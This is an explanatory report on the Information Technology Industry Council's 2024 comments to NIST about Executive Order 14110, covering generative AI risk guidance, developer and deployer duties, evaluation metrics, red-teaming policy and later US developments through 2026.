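# The Information Technology Industry Council's 2024 comments to NIST on Executive Order 14110

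## What did NIST ask, and for whom was ITI answering?

On 2 February 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association of technology companies, sent a 12-page letter about artificial intelligence (AI) to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Three months earlier President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that directed NIST to write a long list of guidance. NIST asked the public for advice before drafting it, and ITI's letter was one of about 240 replies. ITI wanted NIST to tie the guidance to international standards and let companies fit it to the risk of each use of AI.

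### NIST and its risk framework

NIST develops measurement methods and writes technical guidance, for example on how to secure a computer network. It has no general power to regulate companies, and most private firms that follow its advice do so by choice. The advice still matters to them because a regulator or a large customer can use it to judge whether a firm's practices are reasonable.

In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It has four parts, called functions. "Govern" means setting policies for AI risks and deciding who is responsible for them. "Map" means working out what a system is for, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing for those problems, and "manage" means deciding which to deal with first and then doing so. A bank planning a customer chatbot might map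 the risk of wrong answers about fees, measure how often they occur, and manage the risk by limiting what the chatbot does or having staff back it up. Under "govern", the bank would decide who makes that choice. The framework sets out results to aim for and lets organisations choose their methods, which is the feature ITI praised most.

ITI had been writing to NIST about this framework since before the first draft. Its 2022 comments on the second draft were its fourth submission on the subject. In them, ITI welcomed NIST's adoption of some of its earlier suggestions. ITI also repeatedly asked for a separate "respond" function to cover events such as a security breach or a decline in a model's performance. NIST kept incident response under "manage", one of the four functions in the finished framework.

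### The executive order

Biden issued the order, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Three of its sections produced the work on which NIST wanted advice:

- Section 4.1 told NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), and to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do, above all where they could cause harm. It also called for guidelines on red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. Those were for AI developers in general and especially for developers of "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety.
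- Section 4.5 told the Secretary of Commerce to report on ways of reducing the risk of synthetic content, such as labelling it or tracing where it came from. NIST was to contribute to the report.
- Section 11 told the Secretary to produce a plan for working with other countries on AI standards, again with NIST's help.

A chart of the order by the law firm Brownstein lists a 270-day deadline for NIST's section 4.1 work, and the standards plan had the same limit. Both deadlines fell in late July 2024, less than six months after the public's comments were due.

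ITI had already given Congress its view of the order. Courtney Lang, the vice president who ran its AI policy work and the letter's named contact, testified before a House subcommittee two weeks after Biden signed it. Lang (2023), in *Written Testimony of Courtney Lang*, called NIST's new tasks critical to putting AI risk management into practice. Lang was much less enthusiastic about the order's mandatory measures. Developers of dual-use models had to disclose information to the government, and Lang asked who in the Commerce Department would collect it, for what purpose and with what protection. Lang also doubted that the computing power behind a model is a good indicator of its risk. ITI therefore came to NIST's consultation supporting the order's voluntary measures but sceptical of its mandatory ones. Red-teaming, which the letter discusses, involved both.

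The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, and the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) formally notified Congress that March. By then NIST had finished much of the work. The AI RMF predates the order and never depended on it. The Generative AI Profile, the companion that section 4.1 required, came out in July 2024, along with the global standards plan and a companion on secure software development. The report on synthetic content followed that November. The revocation cancelled the instructions to NIST but did not withdraw any of these documents, which remained available as voluntary guidance. NIST had also cited the statute that sets out its functions as authority for the consultation, and the revocation did not affect that statute.

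### The request for information

NIST published its questions on 21 December 2023 in a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which an agency gathers evidence and advice before it drafts anything. Comments were due by 2 February 2024, six weeks later, with the holidays in between. In the notice NIST (2023) capped each reply at 25 pages and refused confidential submissions, so whatever a company told the agency it also told its competitors. (The notice also printed a docket number, NIST-2023-0309, that differs from the NIST-2023-0009 in NIST's *Reminder to Submit Comments by 2/2/2024*.)

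The RFI had three parts, which followed the three sections of the order on safety and security guidelines, synthetic content, and global technical standards. Under each, NIST listed possible topics, many of them quite specific. It wanted criteria for what counts as an AI "error, incident, or negative impact". It asked how well watermarks survive when someone alters the content, how to measure whether a model worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and whether small organisations could afford red-teaming. Across every topic it sought information on cost and ease of implementation. Respondents didn't have to address everything, but NIST said it was especially interested in information that was "specific and actionable" rather than general statements about challenges and needs.

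NIST later posted the comments it had received as a list of 242 entries. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA all filed in their own names. So did several associations that compete with ITI to speak for the industry, including BSA | The Software Alliance, TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce. The rest of the list is very mixed, so NIST could also find many views that ITI's members did not share. It includes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for AI Safety, National Nurses United, Greenpeace USA, a joint filing from twenty states, and thirteen anonymous entries.

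### Whom ITI represented

ITI began in 1916 as an association of office-appliance makers. In its letter, ITI (2024) described its members by sector, from semiconductors and network equipment to software and internet services, but did not name them. Other records identify some of them. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* lists $250,000 in dues to ITI, of which $43,750 went to lobbying. Honeywell, an industrial manufacturer, also reported 2024 dues. In January 2025, Freifeld's Reuters story *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access* described ITI as representing companies like Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Google included ITI among its memberships for 2025. Adobe, IBM, Intel, Palo Alto Networks and Salesforce were on ITI's membership list in spring 2022 and probably still belonged two years later. OpenAI and NVIDIA were members by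 2026 but may have joined after February 2024.

Every company in that paragraph except Honeywell also sent NIST its own comment. Big companies also join more than one association. Accenture paid $350,000 that year to the Business Roundtable, which also filed a comment, so at least three comments represented Accenture's interests. Honeywell filed nothing itself but paid dues to ITI, the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce. Counting the comments to measure support for an idea therefore means counting some companies several times.

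Alongside its members' own filings, ITI's letter mainly provided a record of what they could all accept. In a later letter on economic security, ITI (2025) called itself "consensus-driven" and said the text gave its members' collective opinions and "not the position of any one company". Such a process tends to favour general language, since a member might object to any specific commitment. It also gives a company with a more definite view a reason to write separately.

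ITI can take a consensus position over a member's objection, as it did in a dispute in September 2026. ITI had urged Congress to remove three bills on chip exports from the annual defence policy bill, including the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track the AI chips they sell abroad. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported all three bills and quit the association over the disagreement. An ITI spokesperson told Curi that opposition to the bills was the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership". Anthropic and ITI did not disagree about everything. Earlier that year, according to TechNet, ITI had co-signed a court brief in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War. The 2024 letter is likewise best read as the position of a majority, and we can't tell from the text whether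 any member disliked part of it.

### ITI's stake in standards

ITI has a more direct interest in consensus standards, one subject of the letter, than a trade association usually would. These are voluntary technical standards that interested parties agree on under the rules of a standards body. The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Countries take part through national bodies, and the American one is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A technical advisory group of US experts works out the US position.

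ITI houses INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, which runs the US advisory group to SC 42. INCITS's *Groups* identifies that advisory group as a committee named INCITS/Artificial Intelligence. INCITS's *Contacts/Staff* describes the INCITS secretariat as "administered/sponsored" by ITI. The secretariat has ITI's street address and an ITI email address. ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1 Information Technology* names INCITS as the administrator of US groups to JTC 1 committees, and lists an ANSI associate director as the secretary of SC 42 itself.

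When ITI "strongly" encouraged NIST to put more staff and money into JTC 1, it was recommending a venue whose American side it helps to run, although a secretariat does administrative work and the experts on a committee decide what goes into a standard. The letter does not mention INCITS. NIST's standards staff probably already knew about the connection, but other readers of the public file might not have.

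ITI also became a formal partner of NIST five days after the letter, when NIST (2024) named it among the first members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a body NIST had set up to help develop AI guidance. Accenture, Adobe, Amazon and Anthropic were on the same list.

### The letter in outline

The letter follows the RFI's three parts in order and gives about half its length to the first. ITI made four main requests. It wanted the generative AI companion to focus on risks unique to generative AI and to align with what other countries and international bodies were producing. It wanted red-teaming guidance that varied with the level of risk and could change as methods changed. On synthetic content, it asked NIST to allow for several authentication techniques instead of settling on one, such as watermarking. It also asked NIST to favour international standards over national ones and to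 contribute its own documents to the committees that write them. When Tom Temin of Federal News Network asked Lang what ITI had chosen to comment on, Lang said ITI had tried to cover every area it thought relevant, and first stressed working with international counterparts.

Eight of the letter's fifteen footnotes cite ITI's own earlier work: a set of global policy recommendations from 2021, principles on transparency, a 2023 paper on foundation models and the AI value chain, previous submissions to government, and a paper on authenticating AI-generated content, which ITI had finished weeks before and cites twice. The other seven cite technical standards groups, a draft framework from Singapore, a Google blog post about red-teaming and an Atlantic Council article. On synthetic content, ITI gave what it called a high-level overview and encouraged NIST to read the full authentication paper.

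This was efficient, and it meant NIST could check the reasoning at greater length. But it fit poorly with NIST's request for specific and actionable information. ITI used under half of the 25 pages it was allowed. It gave no figures for what any practice costs, though NIST had asked about cost on every topic. It referred NIST to a June 2023 letter to two senators for details of how its members were using the AI RMF. On most questions NIST learned the industry's position but would have had to look elsewhere, perhaps to ITI members' individual filings, for evidence of what had worked.

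## What did ITI want in NIST's guidance on generative AI risks?

ITI first discussed the new companion to the AI RMF. It asked NIST to name the main risks unique to generative AI and, as in the AI RMF, the outcomes an organisation should reach in managing them. For the bank with a chatbot, one outcome would be that staff know how often the chatbot misstates a fee. The bank would choose its own method, such as running 500 test questions every month. A hospital could pursue the same kind of outcome with different tests, and the outcome would still make sense after the tests had gone out of date.

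ITI also wanted NIST to show where its older frameworks could help. It mentioned the Secure Software Development Framework, which covers how to write software with fewer security flaws, and the Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies use to organise their defences. ITI had raised a similar concern in its 2022 comments, telling NIST that organisations still didn't know how to use the AI RMF and the Cybersecurity Framework together. ITI also asked NIST to keep the "govern" function, because that function gets departments to work together on risk.

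NIST published a draft of the Generative AI Profile in April 2024 and the final version in July. The final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists more than 200 suggested actions and covers 12 risks. Five concern what a model produces: confident falsehoods (which NIST calls "confabulation"), violent or hateful content, sexual abuse imagery, biased or overly uniform output, and copies of protected work. Three concern what people might do with a model, which are spreading disinformation, attacking computers, and developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other four are leaks of personal data, environmental damage, users' over-reliance on AI or emotional attachment to it, and poorly vetted components from suppliers.

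NIST used a broader test than ITI's, including risks that generative AI makes worse as well as those unique to it. ITI's narrower wording would have been hard to apply because, as ITI wrote later in the letter when discussing synthetic content, generative AI "has not necessarily created new risks" but could make existing ones more serious. Taken literally, ITI's request would have kept disinformation, and probably much else, off the list. NIST did narrow the list in another way, by leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

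ITI got part of what it wanted on outcomes and methods. NIST arranged its suggestions under outcomes from the AI RMF, but some name particular techniques, such as removing words from a prompt to see how the answer changes. The document is long and detailed, but it leaves organisations the flexibility ITI wanted, because every suggestion is voluntary and NIST wrote that not every action applies to every organisation.

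ITI's letter probably had little influence on NIST's companion on secure software development. NIST (2024) attributed that document to a workshop held two weeks before the letter, and said in the same notice on the drafts that the replies to the RFI had informed the draft Profile.

### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

ITI wanted NIST to distinguish the developer, which builds a model, from the deployer, which decides how and for what purpose to use it. Suppose a bank buys access to a language model to answer questions about loans. The developer chose the training data and tested the model, so ITI would have it manage the risks in the model itself and document what the model can and can't do. The bank can't do this job because it can't, for example, inspect the training data for people's medical records. It would instead assess the risks of answering loan questions, since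 the developer has no way to check whether the chatbot quotes this month's interest rate.

The bank can do its part only if the developer gives it enough information. ITI's suggestions included:

- what data the developer used and how it dealt with bias in them
- how it checked the integrity of the data, protected sensitive material and controlled access
- the system's limitations and intended uses
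- how the developer evaluated the system, and with which metrics.

For example, if the developer had tested the model mostly in English, a bank with many Spanish-speaking borrowers would need to know that before launch. The bank would also have its own duty to customers. ITI supported telling people about generative AI where they might otherwise be misled. This disclosure might include basic facts about how the system works, its main limitations and whether they can opt out.

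This is a sensible default, and it assigns each company the risks it can see best. It works less well when a third company turns the model into a banking product and sells that to the bank. ITI acknowledged these "integrators" but set out no duties for them. The bank might also train the model further on its own records, which could change the behaviour the developer had tested. ITI also described information passing only from developer to deployer to customer, but if the chatbot starts inventing loan terms, the developer and other banks that use the same model need to know.

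The division also affects who bears responsibility. In 2022 ITI suggested that NIST drop "designer" from its three roles and keep "developer" and "deployer". It argued that the deployer controls much of how people use a general-purpose system. That is true of a loan chatbot, but it is less convincing for a risk such as help with weapons, which comes largely from what the developer's model can do and which a deployer may never have thought to test for.

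In the Profile, NIST treated the supply chain as a separate risk. It warned that when a system contains many outside components, it may be difficult to trace a fault to any one of them, which makes a clear division of duties harder to enforce. It suggested that buyers put quality and security requirements into contracts, secure a right to evaluate the supplier's processes, check suppliers against incident databases and plan a fallback. A large bank could probably negotiate most of this, but a small one might have to accept the developer's standard terms.

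NIST agreed that an action meant for developers may not be relevant to deployers. But it listed the relevant roles for each group of actions rather than each action, so a deployer such as a bank still has to work out which actions apply to it.

### Model cards and the costs of disclosure

Developers often provide this information in a model card, a short document about a model's purpose and performance. ITI said several of its members were using model cards, or similar "system cards", to describe intended uses, limitations and expected accuracy. It thought the cards helped deployers and consumers decide whether and how to use a system. But there was no consistent format yet, and ITI said it might not be "necessary or prudent" to provide a card in every case.

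ITI was cautious about disclosure mainly because of its risks. An attacker could use details of a system's algorithms, data sources or decision-making to find a weakness. Publishing a dataset could expose the people in it. ITI also mentioned sensitive business information, though keeping that secret protects the company rather than the public. It asked NIST to explain these trade-offs in its guidance.

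The security argument is strongest against publishing specifics, such as the exact rules a filter uses to block prompts, and much weaker against disclosing which languages a developer tested or how often the model made mistakes. It also depends on who receives the information, because a developer can give a bank a detailed test report under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a summary. ITI said different audiences need different documentation, but it didn't apply this to the security problem. It also didn't give an example of a model card that had helped an attacker.

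NIST accepted some of the argument. It advised organisations to have policies for documenting the origin and history of training data "while balancing the proprietary nature of training approaches". It also noted that most developers did not disclose the specific sources of their training data, so people often couldn't know whether a model had learned from their personal information. Because disclosure about training data was already so limited in 2024, too little of it was a more pressing problem than too much.

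### Audits in proportion to risk

ITI's "most important" point about evaluation and auditing was that both should depend on a system's risk and context. For example, a bank might use one model to suggest meeting times and another to help decide who gets a loan. Auditing both equally would waste money on the scheduling model or give too little attention to the loan model. ITI saw a role for internal audits, assessments and certifications, and suggested building on the model risk management that regulated industries such as finance already do.

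Matching scrutiny to risk requires someone to establish the level of risk first. This is fairly easy for a meeting scheduler, but the developer of a general-purpose model may learn what it can do only by testing it thoroughly. A light first check could therefore miss the capability that would justify a more thorough one.

ITI knew that this step was missing. In 2022 it had asked NIST for criteria that organisations could use to judge the risk of a particular use, and it again called for guidelines on risk thresholds in its 2024 letter. It also argued in 2022 that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make the risk high, and that missing data should not justify halting all use of a technology. That is right, but missing data don't show that a risk is low either, so a company that wants a lighter audit would still need some evidence to justify it.

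NIST gave ITI part of what it wanted. The Profile lists factors for sorting systems into risk tiers, including the potential for malicious use and harm to public safety. It also suggests independent evaluations whose type and robustness are "proportional to the identified risks". ITI had emphasised internal audits, and NIST adopted ITI's principle of proportion but gave outsiders a larger role. NIST went further by suggesting that organisations set minimum thresholds for approving a release and have a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable.

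Banking has since moved in the direction ITI suggested. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence" (SI), the federal government's current name for AI. The framework extends model risk management and includes a sample method for sorting systems into risk tiers, as well as sections on testing and vendors.

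### The validation techniques

NIST had asked about existing ways to validate and verify AI systems, and ITI listed ten in reply. Three concern the use of data. In the holdout method, developers set aside some data during training and test the model on it afterwards. Cross-validation repeats this with several splits of the data, training a new model for each. Bootstrapping draws many new samples from the same data to estimate how much a result varies by chance.

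Confusion matrices, precision, recall, F1 and ROC curves are ways of counting mistakes. The other entries were sensitivity analysis (changing an input to see how the output changes), adversarial testing, monitoring after release, and explainability tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a result.

An example shows what the counting measures do. Suppose a company builds a filter to block harmful prompts before they reach a chatbot. Testers try it on 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. The filter flags 120 prompts, and 80 of those are harmful. A confusion matrix sets out the results:

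| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, which is 80/120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches, which is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.73. All three are more informative here than accuracy, because the filter is right about 940 of the 1,000 prompts, or 94%, but a filter that flagged nothing would score 90%.

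The company could make the filter stricter, which would catch more harmful prompts but also block more harmless ones. An ROC curve plots this trade-off across every setting. The area under the curve (AUC) reduces it to one number, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Precision also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. If only 10 in every 1,000 real prompts were harmful and the filter made mistakes at the same rates, it would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 44 others, so its precision would drop to about 0.15. A filter that does well in testing can therefore still annoy many customers by flagging harmless prompts.

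These measures suit a classifier, which chooses from a fixed set of labels, because testers can compare each choice with a known right answer. A chatbot's answer about overdraft fees has no single right form. It might state the fee correctly, get the date wrong and leave out a waiver. Before testers can calculate precision or recall, they have to decide what counts as a mistake and have a person or another model grade each answer. The grading is harder than the calculation, and ITI didn't discuss it.

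Some of the other techniques also transfer badly. Cross-validation requires training a new model for every split, which costs far too much for a large language model. A holdout test fails if the test questions were on a public website and ended up in the training data. According to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), NIST's July 2026 platform addresses this by grading models on exclusive data. Sensitivity analysis, adversarial testing (including red-teaming) and monitoring transfer much better. ITI put the whole list under a heading about generative AI without saying which techniques suited it, and left NIST to determine how existing evaluation methods could apply.

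Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, was more sceptical than ITI about AI safety tools and methods. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cited a letter from the House science committee and argued that they are contested and lack scientific validity. The institute wanted NIST to be precise about which problems a method can address, and to include civil society and historically affected communities in reaching agreement. ITI also thought the field was immature, but concluded that guidance should stay flexible and that technical experts from industry and government should lead on standards.

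The filter example lends some support to Data & Society's argument. The arithmetic is correct, but somebody had to decide which 100 prompts were "harmful", and people whom the filter silences or fails to protect might have chosen differently. The measures are still useful because a company can use them to compare two filters on the same prompts. NIST itself referred in the Profile to the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety".

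### Weapons, cyberattacks and incidents

ITI did not answer the RFI's question about measuring weapons risks, or a similar one about whether models make malicious hackers more capable. It discussed attacks on AI systems at some length, but not attacks people might carry out with AI.

Its validation list doesn't fill the gap. Precision and recall count every mistake equally, even though one of the 20 harmful prompts that got past the filter might ask for an insult and another for help growing a pathogen. They also don't measure what the chatbot answered or whether the answer was useful. To find that out, researchers can give one group of people a model and another group only a search engine, then compare how well they do on a relevant task. The difference is called uplift. NIST cited research in the Profile in which language models of the time gave minimal help with planning a biological attack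 beyond what a search engine provided. It still advised developers to prepare a test plan for weapons and cyber capabilities before building highly capable models.

Measuring uplift was hard in February 2024, and the work continues. On 24 November 2026, NIST released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with comments open until 22 February. ITI could hardly have supplied a finished method almost three years earlier, but its members included companies building large models, so it could have told NIST what they had tried or where they were stuck.

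It is more surprising that the 2024 letter doesn't discuss incidents, because the RFI had raised them and ITI had strong views about them. In 2022, besides its "respond" function, ITI had proposed a database of good practices drawn from organisations' responses to incidents. It had also pointed NIST to the OECD's plans for a common reporting framework.

NIST still made incident disclosure one of the Profile's four main concerns. It suggested a minimum set of details for an incident report, such as the system, the date, what happened and whom it affected. It also suggested reviews after each incident and protection for whistleblowers. The bank in the earlier example could use these suggestions to report its chatbot's invented loan terms, although nothing obliges it to do so.

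NIST returned to the subject in May 2026 with a workshop for more than 400 people. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes creating resources to help model developers prepare for incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. ITI had presented this division of duties as fairly settled in 2024, but it evidently still needs work for incidents.

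### Comments on the draft, and the revision of the AI RMF

ITI had another chance to raise these subjects when NIST asked for comments on the draft Profile. NIST's list of about 80 submissions (2024) shows that ITI filed on 2 June 2024, the last day. INCITS, which ITI houses, filed separately the same day. Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI also filed, as did AI safety groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Because so many organisations commented, a resemblance between the final Profile and ITI's requests is weak evidence that ITI influenced it.

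The Profile hasn't changed since July 2024, but NIST is revising the framework it is based on. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note now placed above the original text of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Those instructions concern the framework's subject matter, not the flexible structure that ITI valued. They could still affect the Profile, which covers 12 risks, including disinformation, bias and environmental damage.

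NIST's own pages show no "AI RMF 2.0", although some websites describe one. In June 2026, the framework's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still offered version 1.0 for download and described it as under revision. It also announced an April 2026 concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure. At the end of August, NIST still planned to update the AI RMF Playbook, its voluntary suggestions for using the framework, once the revision was finished. Until the revision is finished, companies are working with the January 2023 framework and the July 2024 Profile.

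## Why did ITI want red-teaming guidance to stay flexible?

ITI asked for flexibility throughout its letter, but for red-teaming it also had a legal reason. Under another part of the executive order, some developers had to report red-team results to the government. ITI thought this requirement would make NIST's voluntary guidance mandatory for those companies.

### What red-teaming covers

Red-teaming comes from cybersecurity, where a company asks its own staff or a hired firm to break into its network as a real attacker would, then fixes the weaknesses they find. AI red-teaming has the same purpose, but ITI pointed out that it looks for a wider set of flaws. A model might give false or harmful answers, reveal private information from its training data, or behave differently after someone has tampered with it. In the interview with Federal News Network, ITI's Courtney Lang added biased results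 and effects on human rights to the list.

AI red-teaming can also take longer than network red-teaming. A network team usually stops once it has extracted some data, which is enough to prove the weakness. ITI noted that an AI team may need to continue after finding the cause, to learn whether an attacker could also change the model's behavior.

ITI then asked NIST to distinguish between red-teaming a model and red-teaming a system. The system includes everything around the model, such as the data pipeline, the user interface and the procedures staff follow. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot's model for months and finds that it handles account information properly. A bank then connects the chatbot to its records, but the bank's software doesn't check which customer is logged in. When a customer asks for a balance, the chatbot reports another customer's. Only a test of the whole system would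 find this flaw, because the model itself works correctly.

ITI thought system testing might help "in certain circumstances", such as particularly high-risk ones. It is useful more widely than that, because customers only deal with the system, and even a routine product can leak data through an ordinary software error. The line between model testing and system testing is also less clear than ITI suggested, since ITI assigned corrupted training data to model testing but the reliability of training data to system testing.

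NIST had good reason to define the terms clearly. Biden's order defined AI red-teaming as testing a system, but its reporting requirement covered how a model performed, so a developer could meet it without testing any finished product. Lang told Federal News Network that organisations were running different kinds of tests, not always consistently, and were still trying to agree on what AI red-teaming looked like.

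### Who would do the testing

ITI claimed there was "not currently a mature cadre of AI red-teamers to conduct external testing". It also warned against simply giving the job to cybersecurity teams, and suggested including employees from outside the development team.

Such employees would have some distance from the people who built the model, but they would work for the same company, which wants to sell the product and usually decides how much of the results to publish. ITI gave no figures for the shortage of AI testers, though it was plausible in early 2024. The shortage was partly due to low demand, since few firms had a reason to train testers when hardly anyone had to hire them. This supports phasing in outside testing more than it supports relying on insiders indefinitely, and ITI didn't propose any way to increase the supply of testers.

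ITI made a stronger argument when it said that red-teaming is not a "silver bullet" and can't by itself assess harm to society. Testers might get a loan chatbot to give one biased answer, but that wouldn't show them whether thousands of answers over a year had steered one group of borrowers towards worse loans. To find out, the bank would need to monitor real results, which is why ITI wanted companies to combine red-teaming with the other practices in the AI RMF.

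### The "de facto mandatory" argument

ITI's central argument has six steps:

1. Section 4.1 of the order told NIST to write red-teaming guidelines, which were voluntary on their own.
2. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to make developers of dual-use foundation models report their red-team results.
3. For those developers, red-teaming would therefore become "de facto mandatory".
4. Red-teaming methods were changing fast, and software might soon do some of the work.
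5. If NIST prescribed one set of practices, companies could be stuck with it after it went out of date.
6. NIST should therefore describe the outcomes it wanted and let companies choose their methods, as it had in the AI RMF.

The order's wording supports the third step better than ITI's explanation did. ITI cited "Section 4.2(C)", but the full reference is section 4.2(a)(i)(C), which covers a model's performance in red-team testing "based on guidance developed by NIST". So NIST's guidance would have shaped the tests whose results the government collected. Until NIST finished the guidance, developers had to report any red-teaming they had done on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities.

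However, the mandatory duty applied only to companies that were building, or intended to build, models above a threshold of computing power, which the order initially set at 10²⁶ operations for most models. Public estimates put the largest models of early 2024 below that threshold. The duty also didn't require a passing result, so a developer could report poor results and still release the model.

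ITI was right to worry that guidance would go out of date. If NIST had written a single red-teaming method into the Generative AI Profile, companies would now be following a method that is more than two years old.

The inference from there to flexible guidance is weaker, because NIST could instead write specific guidance and revise it often. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, takes this approach by calling for institutions that use new evidence to update standards over time. This would require an agency with the staff and political support to keep revising, and the lack of changes to the Profile is a reason to doubt that it would happen.

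### What loose guidance costs

Flexible methods make results hard to compare. Suppose two developers test identical models for harmful advice. The first asks each of 100 questions once, and the model gives a harmful answer to two of them. The second asks each question ten times and counts a failure if any of the ten answers is harmful. If every attempt has an independent 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, the second developer should expect a failure rate of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An official who saw only the 2% and 18% figures would think the second model was far more dangerous, even though the difference came from the number of attempts per question.

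The reporting duty, which ITI cited as a reason for loose guidance, is at least as good a reason for some uniformity. When a company uses red-teaming only to improve its own product, nobody else needs to compare the results, but a government that collects results from several companies does so largely to compare them.

ITI also wanted a system's risk level to determine whether it needed red-teaming and how much. As with audits, this means someone has to know the risk before deciding. That is a bigger problem for red-teaming, which is done partly to find dangers nobody expected.

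A developer could deal with this by running a short standard set of tests on every large model, then investigating further if the results or the intended use raised concerns. Another solution is to base the duties on something known in advance. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would vary them by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But size is a crude guide to risk, and Lang had made a similar objection to using computing power.

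The best reply on ITI's behalf is that NIST could standardise the terms and outcomes and leave the methods open. Every report would state whether testers examined the model or the whole system, which safeguards were on, how many attempts they made and what they counted as a failure. The official in the example would then see why the two figures differed, and either developer could still adopt a better technique the following month.

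ITI wanted standards bodies to define red-teaming. It also observed that nobody knew how the various testing tools compared, which made it harder for organisations to communicate their results consistently. Lang told Federal News Network that standards would be particularly helpful for measurement. But ITI never turned these points into a proposal for what a red-team report should contain.

Even when red teams use the same good reporting format, a skilled team may find problems in a day that a weaker one misses in a month. For a few of the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, there's a good case for shared tests that NIST keeps private and replaces regularly.

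### What others told NIST

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave red-teaming three sentences in its own reply to NIST and, like ITI, didn't want a single approach. It wanted the guidance to vary with the industry as well as the risk, and it reminded NIST that smaller businesses don't have the same resources. It also asked how far a deployer can rely on its vendor's red-teaming, a practical question that ITI missed. The bank example suggests that a deployer can rely on it to find some flaws in the model, but not flaws in the deployer's own connections to customer records. An answer from NIST would have helped many more companies than the few that had to report to the Commerce Department.

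The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that promotes security research and vulnerability disclosure, devoted its comments to AI testing and red-teaming. It called testing a key safeguard against bias, inaccuracy and poor security. Like ITI, it thought testing should be only one part of a wider programme. Its view is somewhat more credible because many of its members do AI testing and might have been tempted to overstate its value. The other safeguards it listed included incident response plans, which ITI left out of its letter.

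Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put red-teaming first among the six topics in its reply. It drew on its earlier analysis, *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, in which it had warned that inconsistent use of the term could mislead policymakers. Both ITI and CSET saw the definition as a problem, but ITI put more emphasis on protecting companies from a premature choice of method.

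### NIST's guidance and the end of the reporting duty

NIST's Generative AI Profile covered red-teaming without prescribing a method. It described teams of ordinary users, experts, or a mix of both, as well as teams that combine people with AI. This left room for the automation that ITI had predicted. NIST also advised organisations to analyse red-team results further before using them to make decisions.

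NIST covered the most capable models in a separate document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). Its AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025. The document set out objectives, such as measuring the risk of misuse, and recommended practices for meeting each one, a structure close to what ITI had requested. It suggested red-teaming to test whether people could get around a model's safeguards. The second draft added material on chemical, biological and cyber risks and on the roles of other companies in the supply chain.

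Four days before ITI sent its letter, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers report safety test results to the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

President Trump revoked the order five days after NIST published the second draft of AI 800-1. The bureau had not finished its reporting rule, and the revocation removed the instruction to write it. ITI's prediction was never fully tested, because final NIST guidance and a permanent reporting rule never existed at the same time.

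### Outside testing in 2026

NIST's AI Safety Institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests companies' models by agreement. In May 2026 it added agreements with three developers, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Government specialists can therefore do some of the outside testing that, in 2024, ITI thought there were too few people to do. ITI now supports this work. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) asked Congress on ITI's behalf to establish CAISI in law and increase its funding.

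The "de facto mandatory" question arose in a new form that summer. In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to show the government powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear which models the review would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration finalised the framework in August but still had not published it in September.

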